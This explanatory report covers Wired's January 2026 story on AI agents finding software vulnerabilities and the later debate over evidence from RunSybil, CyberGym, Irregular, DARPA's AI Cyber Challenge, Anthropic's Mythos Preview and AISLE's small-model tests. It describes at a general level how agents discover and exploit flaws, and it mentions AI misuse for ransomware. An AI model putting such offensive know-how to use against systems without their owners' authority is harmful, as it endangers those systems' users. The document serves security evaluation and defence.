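# Wired's January 2026 report that AI models find software vulnerabilities on their own

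## What Wired reported in January 2026

In mid-January 2026 the technology magazine Wired published *AI's Hacking Skills Are Approaching an "Inflection Point"*, an edition of AI Lab, Will Knight's newsletter about artificial intelligence. Knight reported that AI models had become much better within a few months at finding security flaws in software, and that the same skill would help attackers. The short article relies on one case from a security start-up, one academic's judgement and two test scores, and ends with some possible responses. Other websites reposted the text.

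A vulnerability is a mistake in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets a person make the software do something its owner does not allow, such as hand over another user's records. Large programs nearly always contain vulnerabilities. To use one, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working way to turn the flaw into access or control. Once a vulnerability becomes public, it usually receives a number in a shared catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone who runs the software can tell which flaw a fix is for.

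A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about or have not yet fixed. Attackers value zero-days because there is no patch to stop them. In NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an associate professor at New York University, said zero-day attacks are uncommon because "there are very few people who have the expertise" to find new flaws and build exploits for them. He expected AI to make such attacks more frequent. If a lack of expertise is what limits these attacks, a machine that supplies it matters a good deal, which is why a newsletter item about one start-up's odd alert drew attention.

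For years, software makers have searched for vulnerabilities with an automated method called fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and monitors it for crashes. Fuzzing doesn't take into account what the program is for. Knight wrote about AI agents, which are models that work in steps and use tools. An agent can search through code, run a command on a test machine and use the result to choose the next step. It can in principle detect that a program behaves wrongly even when nothing crashes.

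### The weakness that Sybil flagged

Knight began with Vlad Ionescu and Ari Herbert-Voss, the founders of RunSybil. Their tool, Sybil, combines several AI models with the company's own software to look for openings that a hacker could use. In November 2025, it alerted them to a weakness in a customer's deployment of federated GraphQL, and the alert briefly puzzled them.

GraphQL is a language apps use to request exactly the data they need from a server. In a big organisation, that data is spread across many services, such as one for customer accounts and another for payments. Federation puts these services behind a single entry point, so one request can collect data from several of them. Each service may have its own rules about who can see what, and those rules must still apply when the services are combined. A security gap can therefore appear even if each service looks correct on its own.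 According to the founders, this customer was exposing confidential information without knowing it.

They were surprised that a person would have needed to understand several systems, and how they interact, to see the problem. They searched for a public description of it and found none. Herbert-Voss called the discovery a step change in what models can work out by reasoning. The company told Knight that it later found the same problem in other GraphQL deployments, before anyone had made it public.

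If the account is right, Sybil made a discovery in the strict sense, since nobody had told it the vulnerability was there. It is less clear whether the flaw was also a zero-day. A mistake in one customer's settings exposes that customer but doesn't require a maker to issue a patch. The repeated finds suggest a more general problem, perhaps a design that leads many users to make the same mistake.

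All of this comes from RunSybil itself. Knight named no customer and gave no CVE number or technical description that an outsider could check. Two months later, RunSybil announced new funding and had good reason to mention its best findings. *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire* (Goldman, 2026) and *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security with AI agents* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) both described at some length how Sybil works, but neither mentioned the GraphQL finding.

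*CVE-2025-64530* (2025), an entry published by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw in Apollo Federation, a product for joining GraphQL services. The flaw let some requests bypass the access rules that owners had set. INCIBE dates the entry to 13 November 2025 and gives the flaw a high severity score of 7.5. The technology, the kind of failure and the month all fit Knight's story, but the entry doesn't name a finder or mention RunSybil, so the two flaws may not be the same. If they are, the problem was on public record from the middle of that month, and the founders must have searched before then or missed it. If they are different, someone else was finding access flaws in federated GraphQL at about the same time, which would make Sybil's find a little less unusual.

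The silence is weak evidence against the company. Firms that pay for security tests seldom want the results published, and a tester who reveals a client's weakness will lose clients. Still, a dated technical write-up, a statement from the customer or a CVE entry crediting Sybil would have let other people judge how hard the problem was and whether it was new.

Even a fully confirmed case would show only that a system built on current models can make such a find at least once. It would not show how many false positives (reported vulnerabilities that turn out not to be real) the founders had to throw out that month, or how many real flaws Sybil missed.

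### The company behind the case

RunSybil sells a substitute for security testing that people do by hand. Goldman wrote that companies have long relied on penetration tests, in which outside experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission; bug bounties, which reward independent hackers for reporting flaws; and internal "red teams" that simulate attacks. According to SiliconANGLE, human testing is slow and expensive, so most companies do it only once or twice a year, while bounty hunters tend to look for flaws that are easy to find and pay quickly. Companies release new code between tests, and RunSybil says Sybil can test continuously.

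The tool works on running systems and needs no access to the source code. It uses an application through the same interfaces as any visitor, tests where the login barriers hold, and tries to combine minor weaknesses into a route to sensitive data. According to Goldman, it finds, exploits and documents vulnerabilities "without humans in the loop". She contrasted it with Claude Code Security, which examines an application's source code before the application goes into use. The test scores in Knight's article come from agents that did have the source code, so they measure a rather different task from the one in his opening case.

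Herbert-Voss and Ionescu founded RunSybil in 2023. Herbert-Voss had left a doctorate at Harvard and in 2019 became OpenAI's first security research hire, after sending hacking demonstrations to Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jack Clark, then its head of policy. Ionescu had led offensive security teams at Meta. RunSybil raised $40 million in March 2026 in a round led by Khosla Ventures, at an undisclosed valuation. Other investors included the Anthology Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and Menlo Ventures, and individuals such as Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist. RunSybil's named customers include the AI coding company Cursor, the note-taking company Notion and Thinking Machines Lab. It says it also works for large financial institutions and Fortune 500 companies, which it declined to name.

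The company told SiliconANGLE that Sybil produces 90 per cent fewer false positives than standard security scanners, and that customers have found critical flaws which penetration testers and bounty hunters had repeatedly missed. Herbert-Voss likened the service to having an elite, highly paid team of security researchers. Neither report gives the number of scans or confirmed flaws behind these claims, and standard scanners are notorious for false alarms, so producing fewer is a low bar. The founders may still be right about November 2025, but the article's most vivid evidence came from people with a product to sell, and no outsider had published measurements of that product.

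### Song's judgement and the two scores

The phrase "inflection point" in Wired's headline comes from Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on both AI and security. She told Knight that the security abilities of the leading models had grown drastically in the preceding few months, and that this was an inflection point. The headline is slightly more cautious because it uses the word "approaching." She attributed the change to models that break a problem into parts and reason through them, and to agents that can search the web or install and run software. She also said agents could find zero-days at very low cost.

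Knight cited results from a benchmark, or standard test, that Song had helped to create and that her group had described in *CyberGym* (2025). It consists of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed about 20 per cent of them in July 2025, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, managed 30 per cent by October. That is a fast rise by the standards of most fields, but it is based on only two results, both from one company's models.

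Knight presented the scores as the share of vulnerabilities that the models could find. In CyberGym's main task, however, the agent receives the program's code and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. This takes skill, because the agent must locate the faulty code and work out what would trigger it, but the agent has already been told that a flaw exists. The task therefore tests reproduction of known flaws, whereas Sybil's alert, by the founders' account, was a discovery. The article's wording makes it easy to misread the 30 per cent as the chance that a model will spot an unknown flaw.

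Song proposed that AI companies let security researchers use new models before the general release, and that programmers use AI to write safer code from the start. The RunSybil founders warned that attackers might gain an advantage over defenders in the near term.

### The stronger version of the story

Summaries of the article often go further than Knight did, describing AI models as autonomous researchers that succeed against hardened programs and are starting to surpass human experts. Only "autonomous" has much support in Knight's text. Sybil raised the alert without anyone directing it to the flaw, and Song spoke of agents that find zero-days. But people had built the system around the models, chosen the target and recognised that the alert was unusual.

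The article makes no outright claim about hardened programs. Experts and fuzzers have searched software such as OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic, and the Linux kernel for so many years that most of the easier flaws are gone. One company's GraphQL deployment may be badly set up in ways that no one has ever checked, so finding a flaw there is poor evidence that a model could find one in OpenSSL.

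Knight also did not write that models were overtaking people. Herbert-Voss's "step change" and Song's "inflection point" both refer to improvement over older models. The founders said the find required unusually deep knowledge, which invites a comparison with human experts, but nobody tested an expert on the same system. A model that is improving very quickly could still be far behind a good human researcher or already ahead of one.

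The stronger claims were already circulating before Knight wrote. In October 2025, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argued that AI agents now rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers. Its examples included a criminal who had used Claude to create and sell ransomware, a Chinese testing tool that automates whole attacks, and a research team that had quickly reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. In mid-December, Axios's *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) reported that attacks carried out entirely by AI now looked unavoidable, and that leaders from Anthropic and Google were about to testify on AI and cyber threats before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. Readers who had followed this news could easily think the Wired article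 confirmed more than it did.

Two weeks after the Wired article, Schneier wrote in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that models were improving "faster than I expected" and predicted a major shift of power in cybersecurity. He was discussing a result from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 30 per cent on CyberGym. Using only standard testing tools, the model recognised a flaw that already had a CVE number and wrote a working exploit without looking anything up. This ability is serious because many organisations are slow to install fixes, and the Equifax data breach began with a published but unpatched flaw. The result supports Song's view that models were improving fast, but it has little bearing on whether they could find new flaws, because the model recognised this one rather than discovering it.

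### What is in dispute

Much of the argument since January 2026 has been about what the benchmark scores measure. Song's own group later built a broader test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which covered discovery, proof of concept and repair because existing evaluations didn't cover the whole process. Axios reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that by July several groups were replacing fixed tests with more realistic ones. Many of the older benchmarks had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored too near the maximum for the test to separate them.

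The article did not report a test on heavily tested programs, which would be harder for the models. Finding serious unknown flaws in code that experts have examined for decades would refute the objection that models only find flaws in neglected software. The maintainers of those programs are well placed to judge the findings, because they receive the reports and have to separate the real flaws from the false ones.

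The number of vulnerabilities AI models find doesn't show how much of the work they do alone. Goldman described Sybil as working "without humans in the loop", but such a tool may still depend on a great deal of human work to choose targets and build the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and checks its results. Song's phrase "very low cost" is also unclear. It could mean the cost of computing for one successful run, or the total cost of finding and confirming a flaw, including failed runs and human checking.

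A fair comparison between AI models and people would need the same target and a similar budget. It would also need to specify the people's skill level, because the few researchers who regularly find zero-days are far more skilled than an average tester. Whether defenders or attackers gain more is also an open question. Defenders can search the code before release, but they then have to fix every serious flaw and get the fix to every user, while an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw.

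## The case that AI had crossed a threshold

AI models had been improving at security work for some time before Knight's article. Song and Herbert-Voss made the stronger claim that in late 2025 the models began to do work that had been beyond them a few months earlier. If that was true, anyone who extended the old trend would underestimate what the models could do, and a company that relied on attackers lacking skill would have to reconsider that assumption.

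Informed opinion had changed quickly. In November 2024, Schneier (2024) wrote in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* that AIs "aren't very good at it yet". Two months later, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, found that models had become much better at finding vulnerabilities but still could not beat human experts and struggled with complex cases. By October 2025, Schneier thought AI agents were improving at every phase of an attack "faster than most of us expected".

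### Why a modest skill could matter a great deal

Schneier wrote the October essay on Schneier on Security with Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, and Gadi Evron, a security entrepreneur. Their main argument is that an agent becomes useful once it excels in one of four dimensions: speed, scale, scope or sophistication. A mediocre searcher that can work on a thousand programs at once may find more than an expert who works on one. They expected AI to excel in all four eventually, which would turn rare expertise into something an average criminal can buy.

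The essay's claim that agents already rival elite hackers is somewhat at odds with its prediction soon afterward that the most skilled people would keep an edge for now. The authors labelled their forecasts as speculation.

Herbert-Voss gave a simpler reason in *AI's Hacking Skills Are Approaching an "Inflection Point"*. Hackers take actions on computers and write code, and AI can now do both, so hacking should speed up as those general skills improve. This would happen even if nobody trained a model specifically to hack. The general skills were improving. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

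The October essay argued in part that defenders can no longer count on the time they have usually had between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks. Schneier's January 2026 posts on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the flaw it recognised bear on this point. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quoted Anthropic's report that the model had stolen all the simulated personal data in a reconstruction of the Equifax breach, though it succeeded without custom tools on only a minority of the test networks. A model could become excellent at using known flaws without getting much better at finding new ones, so the result does little to support what Herbert-Voss said about Sybil.

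### How reasoning and tools help

A fuzzer randomly alters a program's inputs, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, and alters those again, millions of times. Fuzzing costs little to run and is very good at exposing careless handling of malformed data. It does badly when an input has to meet several exact conditions at once, because a random change nearly always breaks one of them.

A reasoning model can start from the code instead. Suppose one programmer writes code that reads a number from a file and leaves a later part of the program to check it, while the programmer of the later part assumes the check has already happened. Each part looks fine on its own. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can record the first assumption, follow the number through the program and find that the second assumption contradicts it. Developers have increasingly let models use more computing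 power on such steps before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues credit the practice with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

At that point the model has only a guess, which an agent can test with tools. It can construct an input that should trigger the flaw, run the program and check the result. If nothing happens, it revises or drops the guess. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rising From the Ashes* that building a working exploit is hard, but checking whether one works is usually easy and gives a clear answer, so an agent can make many wrong guesses and still succeed. They add that an agent doesn't tire after thousands of files, and that one model can draw on some knowledge of browsers, compilers and cryptography, where a human team would need a specialist for each. They argue for the potential of such agents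 but report no measurements.

This explanation fits crashes better than it fits Sybil's find. A crash is an unmistakable signal, but a server that returns records it should have withheld doesn't crash, so the agent has to work out who was supposed to see what. Team Atlanta, which built the winning system in the government competition described below, stressed that running many AI agents side by side only helps if something reliable can judge their answers. For access flaws like the one in the GraphQL deployment, a person often does the judging.

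### Irregular's scores

Irregular, a firm that tests the hacking skills of leading AI models, made the most careful case that AI had crossed a threshold. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* argued that models had made real gains on hard, well-defined tasks and could now partly replace scarce experts on some of them, but did not argue that they could carry out a whole attack alone.

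Irregular's public evidence was Cybench, a collection of puzzles from hacking competitions. The best score rose from 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent in November 2025. Most models stayed below 25 per cent through late 2024, and scores rose steeply in the second half of 2025, the period in which Song placed her inflection point. The comparison is rough, because some scores cover only a subset of the puzzles. Some older scores have also been adjusted downwards because the models had probably seen the answers in training.

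To avoid that problem, Irregular writes its own tasks and keeps them private. On the hard ones, which require skills such as combining several vulnerabilities or working out an undocumented protocol, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60 per cent by late autumn. Irregular says these tasks correspond to expert-level discovery and exploit writing. This is the best single piece of evidence public in January 2026 that AI had crossed a threshold, because memorised answers can't easily explain it. But outsiders can't check it. Irregular didn't state how many hard tasks there were, and each point on its curve averages the best models at the time, run with the scaffold the firm was then using. It attributed the jump to better reasoning, training data and scaffolds.

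A sudden jump in scores like this can also come from steady improvement in the models. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time will finish the task about 3 per cent of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 95 per cent, an improvement of about a third, it will finish about 60 per cent of the time. This doesn't refute the threshold view, since defenders care whether the whole task succeeds.

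The same arithmetic helps explain the limits that Irregular reported. In large, untidy networks, the models wrote correct commands and suggested sensible next steps, but they lost track of the overall plan and of earlier findings about the target, and failed to change course when a route was blocked. They failed more often on longer chains of actions. People still had to set goals and correct errors, but Irregular warned defenders not to assume that this would last.

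### The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automated discovery before 2026 was a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and its scored round began in late June 2025. Each team had built a system that combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing. The rules prohibited human interaction during the round, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. The systems ran for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, including curl and Wireshark, in which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. Each system had to produce inputs that triggered the flaws and patches that repaired them.

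Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, the fullest study of the final, that the organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that models could not have seen them in training. No one told the systems what the flaws were or whether a given program contained any, and eight of the 48 challenges in the study had none. This is much closer to discovery than CyberGym's main task. In 32 of the challenges, however, the systems received a recent change to the code and had to search only for flaws that the change had introduced, which narrowed the search a good deal.

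The most quoted result is that AI found 77 per cent of the planted flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that October, credited this to "one AI system", but it was the combined result of all seven teams' systems. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the award ceremony slides by Carney, the programme manager, gave the combined result as 54 out of 70. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now carries a correction saying there were 63 planted flaws, not 70, so the teams together found 86 per cent.

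No single system came near that. *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), listed what each team found and spent. The shares below use the corrected total of 63.

| Team | Planted flaws found | Share of 63 | Spending on AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 68% | $29,400 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 65% | $1,100 |
| Theori | 34 | 54% | $11,500 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 44% | $21,100 |
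| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 44% | $12,200 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 44% | $2,900 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 2% | $700 |

The second row counts against the threshold view. 42-b3yond-6ug built its search around conventional fuzzing, used language models mainly to suggest starting inputs, and found nearly as many flaws as the winner while spending a small fraction as much on models. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same challenges, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws, or 54 per cent. They had pointed it at the right parts of each program, an advantage the competitors lacked, and the organisers had deliberately made many of the flaws in C programs easy to trigger because they wanted to test repair. Even so, the headline figure of 86 per cent is less impressive when fuzzing alone could find 54 per cent.

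The competing systems found 22 of the 29 flaws that the fuzzer missed, which is the relevant result for judging the language models. Some of the 22 required input in a complicated file format, and others could be reached only by passing checks that random changes almost never satisfy. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain to models that could read the code and work out what input it required. One team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, added only language models to plain fuzzing and still found several flaws that the fuzzer could not. However, 15 of the 22 were in challenges where the system was told which code had changed. All the systems missed a few flaws that involved cryptographic calculations, because the models kept making things up partway through.

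The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, six in C programs and twelve in Java, one of which the program's maintainers had found and fixed independently. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. Every team found at least one. These unplanted flaws bear most directly on Song's claim about zero-days, and the systems found far fewer of them than planted ones. The October essay called the 54 planted flaws "new vulnerabilities", which obscured the difference between the two kinds.

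Results were much better than in the semifinal in August 2024, when the teams found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and one real one. The two rounds used different programs, and each finalist received $2 million in between to improve its system, so better models can't account for all of the improvement. According to a DARPA podcast, competitors were sceptical of AI at first and expected traditional program analysis to win, but changed their minds during the contest. Team Atlanta gave a mixed assessment, saying that "AI alone isn't enough".

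Reliability mattered as much as cleverness. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that ran only basic techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three. The systems were worse at repairing flaws than at finding them. The teams patched 43 of the planted flaws, but the researchers also gave two simple AI agents the same job and had people inspect the patches that passed every automatic check. Of those patches, 38 per cent of one agent's and 46 per cent of the other's were wrong.

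DARPA's figure of about $152 is an average for each successful submission, and one flaw could lead to several submissions. The final cost about $359,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw. That total includes patching but not development, and the seven teams often duplicated one another's work.

The competition's dates fit the threshold view less well than its results do. The finalists relied on models such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o3, all released before the months Song had in mind. The competition shows that language models were already adding something to fuzzing by mid-2025, but it can't show that anything special happened in the autumn.

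### What the view predicts

If the models really crossed a threshold in late 2025, maintainers of heavily tested programs should soon afterwards have started to receive AI reports of serious, previously unknown flaws, in numbers that earlier tools never produced. This prediction is the most demanding and the easiest to check. Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026) reported an early sign of it in April: software developers said that models had gone from hallucinating flaws to finding them effectively within a few months. Their account would put the change around the turn of the year, a little later than Song did. A year of high test scores but only trivial or false reports would count heavily against the view.

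The gains should also appear in models from several developers, because the proposed cause is general reasoning and tool use. An improvement limited to one company, or to public tests whose answers are available, would suggest a narrower cause. The limits that Irregular described should also shrink, so that agents can follow a plan for longer and need fewer corrections from people.

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects that AI tools will soon be good enough to find vulnerabilities in a shipped commercial product without its source code. Nearly all the evidence above comes from tests in which the system could read the source, so success without it would extend the claim considerably.

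The October essay by Schneier, Adkins and Evron also implies a prediction. If AI turns rare expertise into a commodity, people with modest skills should begin to find and use flaws that once took a specialist, and the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks should shrink. If only experts get good results from the models, AI has made experts faster, which is a smaller change than the essay described.

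## The case that the claims were overstated

The sharpest dispute about AI and software flaws came three months after Knight's article and concerned a newer model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would not release to the general public because of how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. It also announced Project Glasswing, in which selected companies would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic wrote that many of the flaws Mythos found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

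The most skeptical critics argue that the boldest claims come from firms that sell the models or the scanning. They attribute much of the success to the scaffold, and say an older model with a good scaffold and the same budget would find many of the same flaws. They add that a long list of flaws may include very few that could hurt anyone. Most doubters hold only part of this view, and few think the models are useless.

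### Who gains from the claims

Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play by Anthropic" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points uncritically. After a Mythos scan of curl, its creator, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the hype had been "primarily marketing".

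The security writer Davi Ottenheimer went furthest, describing the security story in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* as "ALL marketing and basically no evidence". He pointed out that Anthropic's Firefox demonstration used only the JavaScript engine, without the browser's main defences, and started from crashes that an older model had already found. That is a fair complaint about the demonstration, but it concerned exploits, and Anthropic's claims about discovery rest on other cases. Even a competitor, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security start-up AISLE, accepted those cases, writing in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the kind of results Anthropic describes are real".

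The doubters' most quoted evidence also comes from a vendor, AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and fixes flaws. The way AISLE's results spread made them look better supported than they were. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, cites a report by the head of the AI company Hugging Face that small models "recovered much of the same analysis", then lists Fort's experiment as a further finding, although the quoted words are Fort's own. Newport also cites Schneier, whose April post relied on AISLE too.

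A commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, and the best check is whether the software's maintainers accept the report and fix the flaw. Some of Anthropic's and AISLE's findings pass that test. There is no public record of such a check for Sybil's GraphQL finding, so commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt it than to doubt the later findings.

### Scaffold or model

Fort's slogan is "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that a company's lasting advantage lies in its scaffold and security expertise. The best evidence for this comes from tests that keep the model fixed and change what surrounds it.

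Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on 144 real flaws of one type, in which an application lets a user open someone else's records. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many of them in its best scaffold as in its worst. Mythos, running in Anthropic's own security tool, found 20, and 14 of the 16 other configurations found more. Semgrep cautioned that it had scored Mythos by a different method, that Anthropic's tool looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and that one of the three scaffolds was a product Semgrep sells.

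Semgrep concluded that the scaffold was "a bigger lever than the model", though the margin was narrow in its own figures. With only a standard prompt, the best model found 5.7 times as many flaws as the weakest.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, found that the scaffold and the model both had large effects on a narrower task, in which an agent must construct an input that makes a real program take a chosen path through its code. The model GLM-5.2 succeeded on 42 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code and 10 per cent in another general-purpose scaffold. Across seven models that all used Claude Code, success ranged from 23 to 55 per cent.

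The best reply to Fort is that scaffolds seem to matter less as models improve. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had four models search a production codebase whose flaws were not yet public, first with a bare instruction and then with a detailed one and a map of how the parts of the code connect. The small model Gemma's yield, weighted by severity, rose by 86 per cent with the added help, while that of GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, rose by 2 per cent, which is within the normal variation between runs. Schneier had also observed that the newest models could do more from a single prompt, without an elaborate set-up.

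Even the bare version of that experiment had some scaffold. Separate software first picked out the files worth examining, and each model later rechecked its own findings. The study shows that a strong model gains little from extra guidance about the code, but not that it could do without the file selection and rechecking.

### Bigger budgets and longer lists

The number of reported flaws can also jump because someone paid for more searching. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) raised this possibility about the rise after April, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Simply running the same model again also produces more findings. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, an average run found between 68 and 91 per cent of what the same model found in two runs.

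Money can't fully replace ability, because extra runs are of little use if the model can't recognise the flaw. It also makes little difference to the owner of a vulnerable program whether the model that found the flaw was cleverer or just cheap enough to run a thousand times. Song's claim already included cheap searching. The spending argument is a valid objection to treating a rising count as proof of a smarter model, and Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos was at discovery on a fixed budget.

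Bug counts are also a poor measure of harm. Stenberg warned that comparing totals isn't always fair because a bug "can be small or big". In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), he had described the flaws AI tools were finding in curl as mostly small mistakes, such as mixed-up variables, although the quality of some reports amazed him. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 265 distinct security flaws across 24 set-ups, and the models rated 91 of them high or critical. Feedback from maintainers suggested that the models' severity ratings were usually too high, partly because the models lacked information about protections elsewhere in the system.

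The number of low-severity flaws a model finds is a poor guide to the danger. However, finding only low-severity flaws does not prove that software is safe, because an attacker can sometimes combine several of them into a serious attack. According to Epoch AI, both Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos could do this.

### What AISLE showed the small models

Within two days of Anthropic's announcement, Fort had tried small, cheap models on two of the flaws Anthropic showcased. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing code of FreeBSD, another operating system, which could give an outsider complete control of a server. The other was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Fort cut out the function, or block of code, that contained each flaw, added some context and sometimes a hint, and asked each model in a single request to look for security problems. The models had no tools, so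 they could not run the code.

All eight models spotted the FreeBSD flaw, a fairly standard failure to check the length of some data, including the smallest, an open-weight model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). Understanding the OpenBSD flaw requires careful reasoning about arithmetic at extreme values, and only one model, GPT-OSS-120b, explained it in full. Qwen3 32B judged the FreeBSD flaw's severity correctly but called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort calls this unevenness a "jagged frontier". He also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their reasoning was plausible, but none found Mythos's solution, and he didn't test their ideas.

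In a third test, more than 25 models examined a short piece of harmless code that looks vulnerable. Several small open models got it right, while many larger commercial ones wrongly reported a vulnerability. This is the weakest of the three results because the exercise is public and probably in the models' training data, and because Fort first ran it in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed it.

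After Fort published, Chase Brower reported on X that GPT-OSS-20b still flagged the patched FreeBSD function as vulnerable. Fort called this a fair test and ran both the patched and unpatched versions through several models three times. The table shows the six models with complete results and Fort's grade for each model's single attempt at the OpenBSD flaw.

| Model | Spotted the FreeBSD flaw | Recognised the fixed code as safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
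|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |

The third column greatly changes how to read the second, because Fort's original test would also have shown all eight models spotting the flaw if they reported a flaw in every function they saw. Three of the models in the table did nearly that. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time on both versions.

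The main objection was that Fort had pointed the models at the right piece of code, and that choosing where to look is most of the work of finding a vulnerability. He conceded that his results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but argued that a well-designed scaffold would cut a codebase into similar pieces.

Semgrep's *Mythos* compared such tests to vendors rushing to show that their tools could find Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw, after everyone knew about it. The company had just measured the effect in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). For each flaw, it gave five models, three of them leading commercial ones, the whole file containing it and asked each model eight times to find the vulnerability. In 80 attempts, the models named the right function as their main finding three times, and never with a complete explanation.

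When Semgrep gave the models only the function, they did much better. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight tries. Semgrep's summary, that models needed "extremely revealing hints", is therefore too harsh for that flaw, but it is about right for OpenBSD, where a full explanation remained rare. Semgrep also has an interest in this result, because its products rely on conventional analysis to narrow the search, and it called the evidence for that approach "not unwelcome".

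### The scan of whole kernels

Later in April, Fort tried to answer the objection in *System Over Model* with a deliberately simple scanner. It gave every file in a codebase to a cheap model, which looked for flaws and then reviewed its own findings in several rounds. The model could search the code for text but could not run it or decide where to go next. Fort used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, for the main scans.

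Fort first tested six models on the complete file containing the FreeBSD flaw, which is more than 1,600 lines long. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and they did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the fixed file. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm every time on the isolated function, now raised none about that flaw. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test, which used the same file and a plain prompt. These results strongly support the argument that scaffolds matter, although Fort built the scanner after he knew about the flaw.

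The scanner then went through the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review. Fort warned that many of these were wrong, and he used stronger coding assistants and human review on only the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. He wrote that "a number" of those were real bugs but didn't say how many. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same file-sharing code and was preparing a fix. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old, and Fort expected its seriousness to depend on how a system was set up. He also reported candidates in OpenBSD but gave no details. All of this, including the tests, cost less than $100 in model use.

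The follow-up answers part of the objection. The scanner found new FreeBSD bugs without being told where they were, so a small model can make real discoveries in an old and actively maintained codebase. Many critics of the first experiment expected less.

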